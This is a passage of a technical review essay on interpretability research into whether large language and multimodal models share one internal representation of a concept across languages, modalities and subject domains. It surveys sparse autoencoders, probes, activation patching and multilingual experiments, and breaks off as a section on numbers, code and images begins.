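# Shared concept representations across languages, modalities and domains in large models

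## What it means for a model to hold one concept in many contexts

The same concept can appear in many forms in the input to large language models and to multimodal models, which also take in images or sound. Consent, for example, can appear as an English word, its Chinese translation, a photograph of a signed hospital form, or a political theorist's phrase about the consent of the governed. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, ask whether a model has one representation of such a concept that all these inputs share, or several separate ones.

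The question matters in practice because developers steer models partly with written rules, such as a rule to respect people's consent. How widely that rule applies depends on whether "consent" corresponds to one thing inside the model, covering medical, sexual, legal and political cases alike, or to several things that share little except the word. If there are several, good behaviour in medical conversations is much weaker evidence of good behaviour in the other cases. Answering the question first requires defining a "thing inside the model".

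### Vectors, directions and superposition

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers from a learned table. Svozil (2026), in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*, uses the word "bank" as an example. Every occurrence of "bank" starts with the same vector, but the model's layers then compute a new vector for each occurrence from the text before it, so "bank" gets different vectors in "central bank" and "river bank".

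Nearly all current language models are transformers, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard picture of how a transformer builds these vectors. Each token position has a vector called the residual stream, which has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back. At any depth, the stream is the original table row plus everything the layers have added so far, and what one layer adds stays there unless another layer removes it. Parts of the layers called attention heads carry information from one position to another, which is how "surgeon" can change the vector at a later "consent".

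Activations are the numbers in the stream at a given moment, and a representation is a pattern in them that stands for something in the input or in the model's reasoning. Often the pattern is a direction, a line in activation space along which one property varies. The classic example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", suggesting that a fixed offset separates male words from female ones. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) generalised this into what researchers now call the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features (interpretable properties of the input) as directions. If two features with directions $W_1$ and $W_2$ are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, the activation is $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$.

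A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, and a model needs far more features than that. But high-dimensional spaces contain an enormous number of *almost* perpendicular directions, and "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) showed that small networks use them. In one example, a network had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Representing more features than dimensions in this way is called superposition, and it causes interference between features. If an activation is $h = au + bv$, for unit directions $u$ and $v$, then reading off the first feature gives $a + b(u \cdot v)$, and the second term is noise. Svozil estimates that the noise from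 *k* random-like features in *d* dimensions grows as $\sqrt{k/d}$, so a hundred active features in a 10,000-dimensional stream would add noise of about a tenth of the signal to each reading.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version is false because, for example, some language models represent the days of the week on a circle. The weak version is very hard to refute, and Lee, Canby and colleagues doubt that it should be called a hypothesis. Results also depend on how the researcher defines the feature. In a small transformer trained on the board game Othello, simple classifiers could tell black pieces from white ones in the activations only 62–75% of the time. Accuracy rose to 99% when researchers trained the classifiers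 to tell "my piece" from "your piece" instead. Someone looking for the concept of consent could likewise miss a perfectly linear representation by testing for a distinction that the model does not use.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron can respond to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to treat as a feature. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues addressed this problem with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Each item is called a latent and has its own direction and activation value.

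The version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet has three formulas. The encoder computes how active each latent *i* is on an activation vector **x**:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{W}^{enc}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{enc}_i)$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the latents' directions $\mathbf{W}^{dec}_i$:

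$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{dec} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{W}^{dec}_i$$

Training minimises the average of a loss that adds the reconstruction error to a penalty on activity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{W}^{dec}_i\|$$

In a made-up example with two dimensions and three latents, the first dimension stands for "hospital", the second for "permission", and the activation is **x** = (3, 4). The dictionary holds the directions (1, 0) for hospital, (0, 1) for permission and (0.6, 0.8) for hospital permission. The encoder weights equal these directions, the encoder biases are −4, −4 and −0.1, and there is no decoder bias. The first two latents are ReLU(3 − 4) = 0 and ReLU(4 − 4) = 0, and the third is ReLU(1.8 + 3.2 − 0.1) = 4.9. The reconstruction is (2.94, 3.92), with a squared error of 0.01. With λ = 0.1, the loss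 is 0.01 + 0.49 = 0.50. Using the two general latents at strengths 3 and 4 would reconstruct **x** perfectly, but the loss would be 0.70. The penalty can therefore make the loss lower for a narrow latent that represents a frequent combination than for two general ones, even if the model itself adds the two general directions together.

SAEs also miss some of the information in a model's activations. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. A model may still represent consent even if the dictionary has no latent for it.

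In 2026 several researchers went back to studying individual neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model as sparsely as SAE latents do. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay presented as a working hypothesis, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the famous messy neurons. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately, but notes that the exact figure depends on choices such as whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing. The neuron counts therefore cannot settle whether a model holds one concept across contexts, because counting requires first deciding what counts as one concept.

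### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a property, such as whether the people in a story have agreed to what happens to them. A linear probe learns a weight vector **w** and scores each activation **x** by **w** · **x**. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, but this evidence is correlational, and the rest of the model may not use that information.

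The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no training. At the end of a transformer, a matrix turns the last vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The lens applies that matrix to a vector from a middle layer to see which words it is closest to. This method too shows only correlation, and it is biased for questions about language because its output is always tokens. Even a concept that belonged to no language would show up as a word of some language.

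Activation patching is a causal test. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, such as a story in which a patient signs a form and one in which the patient refuses, then copies activations from the first run into the second at a chosen layer and position. If the model now answers as though the patient had signed, the copied activations carry information that drives the answer. Copying a whole vector shows which layer and position hold that information, but not which part of the vector matters. The researcher has to patch one or a few directions to find that out.

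Steering is also an intervention, in which experimenters add a direction to the activations, or turn up a latent, and watch how the behaviour changes. When Templeton and colleagues amplified a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude 3 Sonnet's output shifted towards the bridge. Steering shows that a direction can cause a behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that the model relies on that direction without intervention. Experimenters therefore often also remove the direction and check whether the behaviour weakens.

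### Four meanings of "the same representation"

Two inputs can share a representation in at least four senses. They may activate the same latent of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Their representations may point in the same direction. Their representations may lie in the same subspace, a plane or higher-dimensional slice of the activation space. Or their representations may play the same causal role, with the same effects on later layers and on the output. Papers easily switch between these senses, but two inputs can share a representation in one sense and not in another.

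In models that place pictures and text in one space, latents for the same concept can have different directions. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, trained one SAE on image vectors and another on text vectors from such models, then matched latents that tended to be active on the same captioned photographs. In the model CLIP, an image latent and a text latent for baseball had a correlation of 0.67, yet the cosine distance between their directions was 0.42, an angle of about 55 degrees. (Identical directions would be at 0 degrees, and random ones near 90.) They also prove that an idealised SAE trained on both kinds of vector will give the two directions separate latents if its dictionary is large enough, but will merge distinct directions if its dictionary is too small. One latent can then cover both pictures and text even though the model has no common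 direction for them. Latents depend on the SAE as well as the model, an objection reflected in the title of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025).

Representing a concept can take a subspace rather than a single direction. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives the days of the week as an example. Monday and Thursday point in different directions within one plane, and the model computes with that plane. Medical and sexual consent could be related in the same way, in which case comparing single directions would understate what they share.

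Yao and colleagues show that a steering vector and a probe are different mathematical objects, so claims that they point in the "same direction" need care. If we double the first coordinate of the activations in a simple network without normalisation, and adjust the next layer's weights to compensate, the network still computes the same outputs. But a steering vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), while a probe (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 1), and the cosine between them drops from 1 to 0.8. The angle between a medical-consent probe and a sexual-consent steering vector would therefore depend partly on the choice of coordinates.

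Causal role is the sense that matters most for a written rule, and it too can vary independently. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so parts with different output directions can support the same answer. They also found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that pushes the output towards "John" in two unrelated cases, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's direction and immediate effect are the same in both cases, but the cases share only a name. The senses of "consent" could likewise share a direction because they share a spelling, so any claim based on a shared direction has to rule out that explanation.

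### Kinds of context, and kinds of ambiguity

A model may share a concept across languages, across modalities (kinds of input, such as text and images) or across subject domains, and evidence of one kind of sharing does not imply the others. Templeton and colleagues report many latents that respond to one concept in several languages and in both text and images, although they trained their SAEs on text alone. For domains, the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites Marks and Tegmark's finding that one linear probe could tell true statements from false ones across diverse topics. A good translation keeps the meaning fixed, so if a model represents a sentence and its translation separately, that reflects the model rather than a difference in meaning. When the subject changes from surgery to government, the meaning of "consent" may change as well, so separate representations may be correct.

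A polysemous word has several related senses. Polysemy is easy to confuse with polysemanticity, where one neuron responds to unrelated things, such as citations and Korean text. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, distinguish the two and use polysemy to study polysemanticity. Their test has 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, half with the same meaning and half with different ones. It checks whether the word's most active sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent in GPT-2 small is the same in both sentences. Deeper layers separated the senses better. However, the test labels each pair only "same" or "different", which is too coarse for a word like "consent", whose senses are related but not identical. For example, outer space and the space between someone's teeth are labeled different, but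 an open space in the jungle and the space between the teeth are labeled the same, so an SAE would score worse for giving the jungle and teeth senses separate latents.

### Four views of how far the sharing goes

According to the language-independence view, large models represent many concepts in a form that is not specific to any language, translating into it near the input and out of it near the output. On the dominant-language view, the space is also shared but is centred on one language, usually English, because English makes up most of the training text. On the fragmentation view, a concept that people name with one word is, inside the model, a collection of narrower representations, each specific to certain contexts. On the coexistence view, models have both general directions that track a concept in every subject area and specific directions that track it in only one.

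## The view that models store concepts independently of language

On the language-independence view, large models mostly use one shared concept of a book rather than a separate one for each language, so "book", "Buch" and "livre" have roughly the same representation in the middle layers. The model still has to keep track of the language to answer in the right one. The view holds that the activations encode concept and language separately, so a researcher should be able to change one without changing the other.

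### Latents that respond in many languages

The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet gives the simplest evidence that a model can share a concept across languages. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in parentheses. In every language, the bridge latent had the highest average activation of any latent in the largest of the three dictionaries.

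This was a basic check on one latent with an unusually clear meaning. A landmark such as the Golden Gate Bridge is an easy case because every language refers to the same object, and some of the names transliterate the English one (the Japanese sentence begins "Gōruden Gēto Burijji"). The Chinese and Vietnamese names translate "golden" and "gate" instead, so similar sound cannot explain the whole result.

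Another latent in the same model responds to errors in computer code. It was active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, and on different mistakes such as dividing by zero, but not on "rihgt" in an English sentence about walking directions. So the latent tracks a kind of mistake rather than a particular string of letters. When Templeton and colleagues increased its activation on correct Python code, the model produced an error message. When they set it far below zero on faulty code, the model gave the output that the code would have produced without the bug.

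A latent that responds in six languages could still be a by-product if the model computes its answers using separate representations for each language. To check this, researchers have to trace the computation from input to answer.

### Finding an opposite in three languages

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents across all layers. It is related to the SAE and learns to reproduce what the model's neurons compute. Like an SAE, it has only a few latents active at a time. Researchers can trace which latents influence later ones and draw the result as a graph.

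The three graphs were very similar. Latents for smallness and latents for giving an opposite together activated latents for largeness. In parallel, other latents detected the language from cues such as the opening quotation mark and steered the output towards the word for "large" in that language. Lindsey and colleagues classed 27 latents in the graphs as multilingual, and 20 of them were active on all three prompts. Only 10 were influential enough to stay in all three graphs after the researchers pruned the weaker ones, so the languages share many latents, but the influence of those latents differs between languages.

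Next they intervened on each ingredient separately:

- **Operation.** They suppressed the "opposite" latents and added latents from an English prompt that asked for a synonym. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the original prompt.
- **Operand.** They replaced the smallness latents with heat latents from an English prompt about "hot". The model gave the opposite of "hot", again in the right language.
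- **Language.** They replaced the latents that detect the language. The model gave the same answer in the new language.

The replacement latents for the first two swaps came from English text but also worked in French and Chinese, so the languages share them in the causal sense. The synonym swap needed unnaturally strong activation, six times the level in the synonym prompt. It began to work at about four times that level in all three languages, which at least suggests that English was not much easier to edit than French or Chinese.

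To find out whether this was typical, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. If *A* is the set of latents that are active anywhere in one version and *B* the set for its translation, the overlap is

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Overlap is the number of latents active in both language versions of a paragraph, divided by the number active in at least one. If 60 latents are active in both versions and another 40 in only one, the overlap is 0.6. Unrelated paragraphs served as a baseline. The first and last layers were highly language-specific, and the middle layers overlapped much more. Claude 3.5 Haiku also had more overlap between languages than a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages. Chinese doesn't share an alphabet with either of them, so spelling is unlikely to explain the overlap.

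Lindsey and colleagues chose these case studies from their successes, and say their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The graphs also omit part of the mechanism, because the "opposite" latents work partly by changing where the model's attention heads attend. The multilingual latents for "large" push more directly towards the English word than towards its equivalents in other languages, so Lindsey and colleagues describe a multilingual representation with English as the default output.

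*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) also reports shared representations and consistent circuits for equivalent questions in different languages. In that study, changing a small set of language latents in the final layers was enough to change the output language.

### Separating a concept from its language

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested the view on open models with activation patching alone, so the results do not depend on a learned dictionary of latents. Their prompts were short lists of translations, for example five English words with their French equivalents, then "cloud" and an opening quotation mark where the French word should go. The model should continue with the start of "nuage". The words came from a list of 200 basic English words that a picture can illustrate. They accepted every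 translation in a large multilingual dictionary, and left out pairs of concepts whose words began with the same token in any of the languages, so that shared spelling could not be mistaken for a shared concept.

The first experiment used two prompts at a time, which I will call the donor and the recipient. The donor might ask for "book" to be translated from German into Italian, and the recipient for "lemon" from French into Chinese. Dumas and colleagues copied the vector at the final quotation mark from the donor into the recipient at one layer, then looked at which word came out. Llama 2 7B, a model from Meta, has 32 layers, numbered from 0 to 31, and the answer depended on where the copying took place:

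| Layer of the copied vector | Typical answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 16–31 | "book" in Italian |

Before layer 12, the vector at the quotation mark holds nothing specific to the translation, so replacing it doesn't change the answer. From layer 12, it contains the output language, so copying it from the donor prompt makes the model translate the recipient prompt's word, "lemon", into Italian. From about layer 16, the vector also contains the concept, and the answer comes entirely from the donor. These results are averages over 200 pairs of prompts, with 41 donor concepts and 38 recipient concepts.

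The order may not hold for every model or task. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B the middle stage was weaker, which suggests the two steps overlap more. Dumas and colleagues also cite Fierro and colleagues, who found the opposite order when models recall facts.

"Lemon" in Italian is an answer that neither prompt asked for, and it may look like proof that concept and language are separable. But two hypotheses fit the result. On the first, the vector for concept *C* in language $\ell$ is a sum of two parts:

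$$h_{C,\ell} = z_C + z_\ell$$

On the first hypothesis, the concept part $z_C$ is the same in every language, and the model needs only one procedure per output language to turn it into a word. On the second hypothesis, concept and language are entangled. German "Buch" and Dutch "boek" have separate vectors with no common part to extract, and the model has a separate procedure for each direction of translation between every pair of languages. Ten languages would require 90 translation procedures, compared with ten output procedures on the first hypothesis. An entangled model could still turn the French word for "lemon" into the Italian one by first selecting Italian as the output language and then applying its French-to-Italian procedure.

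Dumas and colleagues separated the hypotheses by averaging. They took several donor prompts with the same concept in *k* different input languages and averaged the vectors at the last token of the word to be translated. If concept and language are separable, the average is

$$\bar{h} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h_{C,\ell_i} = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

If concept and language are represented separately, averaging a concept's vectors across languages keeps the concept part $z_C$ at full strength and mixes the language parts. If they are entangled, there is no separate $z_C$ to take out of the sum, and the average is a mixture of unrelated vectors. Suppose there are five perpendicular vectors of length 1, one for each language. The dot product of their average with any one of them is 1/5, so the procedure for each language's words, such as German, receives a fifth of its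 usual signal, and translation should get worse.

Dumas and colleagues took the vectors for a concept from donor prompts, averaged them over German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and inserted the average into a French-to-Chinese prompt at the word to be translated, from a chosen layer onwards. When they started at layer 15 or earlier, Llama 2 7B gave the donor concept in Chinese, and it assigned the right answer a higher probability than when the vector came from a single donor prompt. Averaging over five prompts with different examples but the same pair of languages brought no such gain, so the improvement came from mixing languages. They compare this to a majority vote, since a model may map a word onto its concept badly in one language and the other languages correct the error.

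The same improvement appeared in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B, a model trained specifically to be multilingual. The averaged vectors also worked outside translation. When Dumas and colleagues inserted them into prompts asking for a dictionary definition, the models wrote definitions about as close to the reference definitions as when given the word itself, and sometimes closer.

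I think this is the best single piece of evidence for the view, but it rules out only complete entanglement. A more realistic formula might be

$$h_{C,\ell} = z_C + z_\ell + e_{C,\ell}$$

where the last term is whatever is peculiar to that concept in that language. Averaging shrinks this term too, so the experiment would succeed whenever $z_C$ is strong enough for the later layers to use. Dumas and colleagues themselves say that concept and language may be entangled in subtler ways. Nor can averaging tell whether the common part is neutral or resembles English, which Wendler and colleagues had argued from the logit lens.

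The choice of concepts is the other main limit. Dumas and colleagues tested concepts such as books and lemons, which are much the same everywhere, and they note that more complex concepts might behave differently. They also did not test concepts that belong to one language, such as German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and close to nature. The peculiar term could be large for consent, which no picture captures and whose legal meaning varies between countries.

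### Grammatical concepts

Grammar allows a test on abstract concepts such as past tense and plural number, which have no single word or image and which languages mark in very different ways. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for these concepts in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, using annotated sentences in 23 languages.

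In one study, researchers trained a probe on the model's middle-layer activations for each combination of language and grammatical concept. They also trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on that layer and estimated how much each of its latents contributed to each probe's score. They then compared the 32 most influential latents for each probe across languages. The overlap reached 50% for some concepts, and one latent was among the most influential in all 15 languages in the study that have grammatical gender.

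The number of languages per latent roughly followed a power law, with many latents mattering in only a few languages and a small number mattering in nearly all. When Brinkmann and colleagues removed every latent that was influential in at least two languages, the average accuracy of the Llama probes fell to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of those latents lowered it almost as far, to 64%.

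They also changed single latents while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Changing one latent was often enough to turn a present-tense translation into a past-tense one, or a masculine pronoun into a feminine one, and this rarely affected the other grammatical concepts. For some concepts, changing one latent was not enough, and large changes sometimes produced nonsense.

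Some of this evidence is weaker than the percentages make it seem. The removal experiment measured the effect on probes, and Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some latents with a large effect on a probe had little effect on the model's output. Their SAE was also trained mostly on English text. When its reconstructions replaced the real activations, Llama kept about 93% of its predictive performance on English but only 81% on Chinese, where 0% is its performance with the activations set to zero. The SAE may lack latents specific to Chinese, in which case the study overstates how much the languages share.

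Over 90% of Llama 3's training text was English, while Aya's developers designed it for all 23 languages, yet the overlap was largely similar in both models. Shared grammar does not seem to require a balanced mix of languages.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues studied circuits, the chains of components that carry out a task. In a case study of English and Chinese, they found evidence that models use the same circuit when the two languages use the same grammatical process. They also asked whether models use different circuitry when the grammar differs. Different circuitry would be reasonable in that case, because languages divide grammar up differently. Finnish has many more cases than German, for example, and a noun can be masculine in one language and feminine in a closely related one. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that a fully shared representation could carry the associations of one language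 into another, and that nobody knows how much sharing would be best.

### Separate attention heads for language and meaning

These experiments all concern words or small points of grammar. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads during the translation of whole sentences. They tested 20 translation directions, from English into ten languages and back, in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

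Lasnier and colleagues used prompts with five example translations and no instruction, and corrupted the examples in two ways. In one version, the translations were correct but in a mixture of languages, so the examples no longer showed which language to produce. In the other, they replaced the translations with random sentences in the right language, so the examples no longer showed that the output should mean the same as the input. They then restored the normal output of one head at a time and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct next token. Heads that raised it in the first version are called language heads, and heads that raised it in the second are called translation heads.

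Fewer than 1% of the heads made a marked difference, and they were largely the same ones in every translation direction. The two groups overlapped little. Of the heads in the top 5% of either group, only 13% were in the top 5% of both. Adding the average outputs of about 1% of the heads in each group made Gemma-3-12B translate without instructions about as well as it did with them. Combining the translation heads' vectors from one translation direction with the language heads' vectors from another reduced quality only slightly.

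The geometry of the vectors is consistent with this. For the most important translation head, vectors from different translation directions generally had cosine similarities of 0.7 to 0.9. For the most important language head, vectors were similar mainly when the target languages were the same or related, such as Spanish and Portuguese. Lasnier and colleagues also checked which tokens were closest to the vectors of a smaller Gemma model. The language vectors were closest to words connected with the target language, such as "Quebec" for French, while the translation vectors were closest to a mix of tokens from many languages and scripts, with no clear preference for English.

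A translation vector is an average over many different sentences, so it cannot contain the meaning of any one of them. It is closer to an instruction to keep the meaning the same. The study therefore shows a shared operation, like the "opposite" operation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but provides less evidence about whether the concepts inside the sentences are shared.

It also found two exceptions, Wolof and English. Wolof, a West African language with little text online, had similarities about 0.3 lower than the other languages, and the models translated it badly. When Lasnier and colleagues disabled 1% of the language heads, Gemma still wrote English when translating into English, but when translating out of English it could no longer stay in the target language and mixed several languages in one sentence.

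### How training produces shared representations

Language models ordinarily learn to predict the next token, without labels showing that "house" and "casa" mean the same thing. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) propose that languages come to share representations because a model's capacity is limited. A model can begin by memorising each language separately, but it has a fixed number of weights, and one shared representation of a house takes up less capacity than sixteen separate ones. As the model learns more during training, the separate representations should merge.

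Researchers tracked how language information changes during training in BLOOM, a family of multilingual models with published checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training). They first trained probes to identify a text's language from the vector at a single token. After 1,000 training steps of BLOOM-560M, the smaller of the two models tested, the probes did well at every layer. After 400,000 steps, accuracy in the first layer had dropped to 57%. It rose until layer 5, declined until layer 14 and then recovered towards the output. This roughly matches the language-independence view, which predicts that the language is hardest to identify in the middle layers and clear again near the end, where the model has to choose a word.

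Their second test examined individual neurons. They took 200 word senses, such as "house" and "earthquake", collected sentences with and without each one, and machine-translated the sentences. They then scored every neuron on how well its activation distinguished the sentences that contained the concept. If the same neurons specialise in "house" in English and in Spanish, the neurons' scores in the two languages should be correlated. The correlations were fairly weak after 1,000 training steps and much stronger after 400,000.

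Alignment was often highest between languages with the same script, so spelling probably plays some role. But Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, which are related and use four different scripts, also aligned well. Riemenschneider and Frank then manipulated neurons they had identified from Spanish text. Once a model showed this alignment, the manipulation produced coherent English text instead of Spanish, which fits both a shared representation and a default to English.

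Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, followed learned latents instead of neurons. Training a separate SAE for every checkpoint would produce dictionaries that nobody could compare directly. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. For checkpoints *c* with activations $\mathbf{x}_c$, it computes

$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c \mathbf{W}^{enc}_c \mathbf{x}_c + \mathbf{b}^{enc}\Big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}_c = \mathbf{W}^{dec}_c \mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}^{dec}_c$$

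All checkpoints share the latent activations **f**, but each has its own encoder and decoder weights. To see when a latent matters, Bayazit and colleagues estimate its effect $E_c$ at each checkpoint, meaning how much the model's preference for the correct verb form ("the parents were" over "the parents was") would weaken without it. They then divide by the total:

$$\frac{|E_c|}{\sum_{c'} |E_{c'}|}$$

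Pythia-1B, for example, moved during training from using a fragment of spelling towards using something closer to a grammatical concept. One latent for the letters "-ans" had shares of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15 after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, so it mattered most at the start. A latent for plural nouns that refer to people had shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 at the same points.

Checkpoints of the multilingual BLOOM-1B, taken between 550 million and 341 billion training tokens, reportedly show language-specific concepts gradually giving way to more universal ones. BLOOM's accuracy on verb agreement levelled off at around 55 billion tokens, but its activations kept changing after that. Two checkpoints can therefore do equally well on a test while representing the material differently, and we cannot tell from a model's good performance in several languages whether it has one concept or many.

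The timing in both studies is consistent with the capacity explanation but does not establish it, because longer training changes much besides how much of a model's capacity is in use. Lindsey and colleagues also found more sharing between languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, which seems to contradict the explanation, since a larger model has more capacity and should share less. But they compared only two models, and larger models usually learn from more text, so their capacity may be just as limited relative to what they learn.

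Sharing concepts between languages could also help models of any size, since anything the model learns about houses from English text becomes available in French. Brinkmann and colleagues similarly suggest that a model first learns solid abstractions from one language with plentiful data, and that these then make other languages easier to learn. They cite an experiment by Schäfer and colleagues with English and an artificial copy of English, in which small models trained on little data did better in both languages when one of them dominated the training data.

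On either explanation, a model learns to share concepts between languages from large amounts of text, and this sharing can be weak when text is scarce, as with Wolof. A concept such as consent could therefore be well shared between English, French and Chinese but poorly connected to a language the model has rarely seen.

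## The view that the shared space is built on the dominant language

English was repeatedly the default in experiments on shared concepts in both Claude 3.5 Haiku and BLOOM, as the dominant-language view predicts. If the shared space is organised around the main training language, concepts from other languages may shift towards their nearest equivalents in that language, and the model should retrieve knowledge more easily in it than in others.

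### English words in the middle layers

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) provided the first systematic evidence. The researchers applied the logit lens to Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese, using prompts with one obvious answer. In one task, the model saw four French words with their Chinese translations, then "fleur", and had to produce the Chinese for "flower". The researchers chose words that are a single token in both Chinese and English so that they could measure the probability of each version at every layer.

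In the first half of the layers, neither the English word "flower" nor its Chinese equivalent had noticeable probability. The probability of "flower" then rose sharply, although the prompt contained no English, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, English dominated from layer 41 to layer 70. A fill-in-the-blank task entirely in Chinese gave the same pattern. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, however, the probability of the Chinese word rose as early as that of the English one.

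This looks like translation through English, but Wendler and colleagues drew a more careful conclusion. They measured how closely a middle-layer vector $h$ lines up with the vocabulary, using what they call token energy:

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{average of } \cos^2(h, u_t) \text{ over all tokens } t}{\text{average of } \cos^2(u_s, u_t) \text{ over all pairs of tokens } s, t}$$

Here $u_t$ is the output vector of token $t$, which the model multiplies with $h$ to get that token's score. An energy of 1 would mean that $h$ lines up with the vocabulary as well as a typical token does. In the largest model, the energy stayed around 20% until layer 70, then climbed to 30% as the answer switched to Chinese. Much of the middle-layer vector therefore points in directions that the logit lens doesn't detect. Wendler and colleagues concluded that the model works with concepts that are "biased toward English".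 The vector for a flower is distinct from the English word "flower" but lies closer to it than to the Chinese translation.

### The semantic hub hypothesis

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, extended the idea from single words to ordinary text, and from languages to other kinds of input. They borrowed the name from a neuroscience theory in which one brain region, the hub, combines information from sight, hearing and other senses. Their hypothesis consists of two inequalities.

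Let $M(w)$ be the model's middle-layer vector after reading a Chinese text $w$. Let $w'$ be the English translation and $u$ an unrelated English text. The first inequality states that translations lie closer together than unrelated texts do:

$$\text{sim}(M(w), M(w')) > \text{sim}(M(w), M(u))$$

The second concerns the dominant language. Let $e$ be the output vector of the next word in English, and $c$ the output vector of the same word in Chinese:

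$$\text{sim}(M(w), e) > \text{sim}(M(w), c)$$

For example, after the Chinese for "This paper is so hard to", the vector should be closer to the English word "write" than to its Chinese equivalent. If the dot product measures similarity, the closer word is the one to which the logit lens assigns the higher probability.

Wu and colleagues tested the first inequality on 5,260 professionally translated pairs of English and Chinese sentences. They used Llama 2 and Llama 3, which were trained mostly on English; Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese; and BLOOM, whose training text was more balanced. In all four models, the representations of translated pairs were more similar than those of mismatched pairs, most clearly in the middle layers.

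A shared topic might be enough to make a sentence closer than a random one. In another experiment with a stricter control, they compared sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with a formal notation that marks who sold what to whom. The sentence was closer to the correct formula than to one with the two names swapped, so shared words can't explain the match. BLOOM did little better than chance on this test.

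To test the second inequality, they gave a 32-layer version of Llama 3 the beginnings of 1,000 Chinese Wikipedia texts. In the early layers, the vector was not clearly closer to either the Chinese or the English version of the next word. From about layer 17 to layer 31, it was closer to the English word.

Baichuan-2 showed the reverse. When it processed English text, its middle layers were closer to Chinese, and they became closer to English only towards the end. I find this the most persuasive result for the dominant-language view because it shows that the pattern depends on the training text, not on a quirk of English words that would place them near everything in any model.

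### Numbers, code, pictures and sounds

Wu and colleagues found similar patterns for inputs that aren't in a human language at all:

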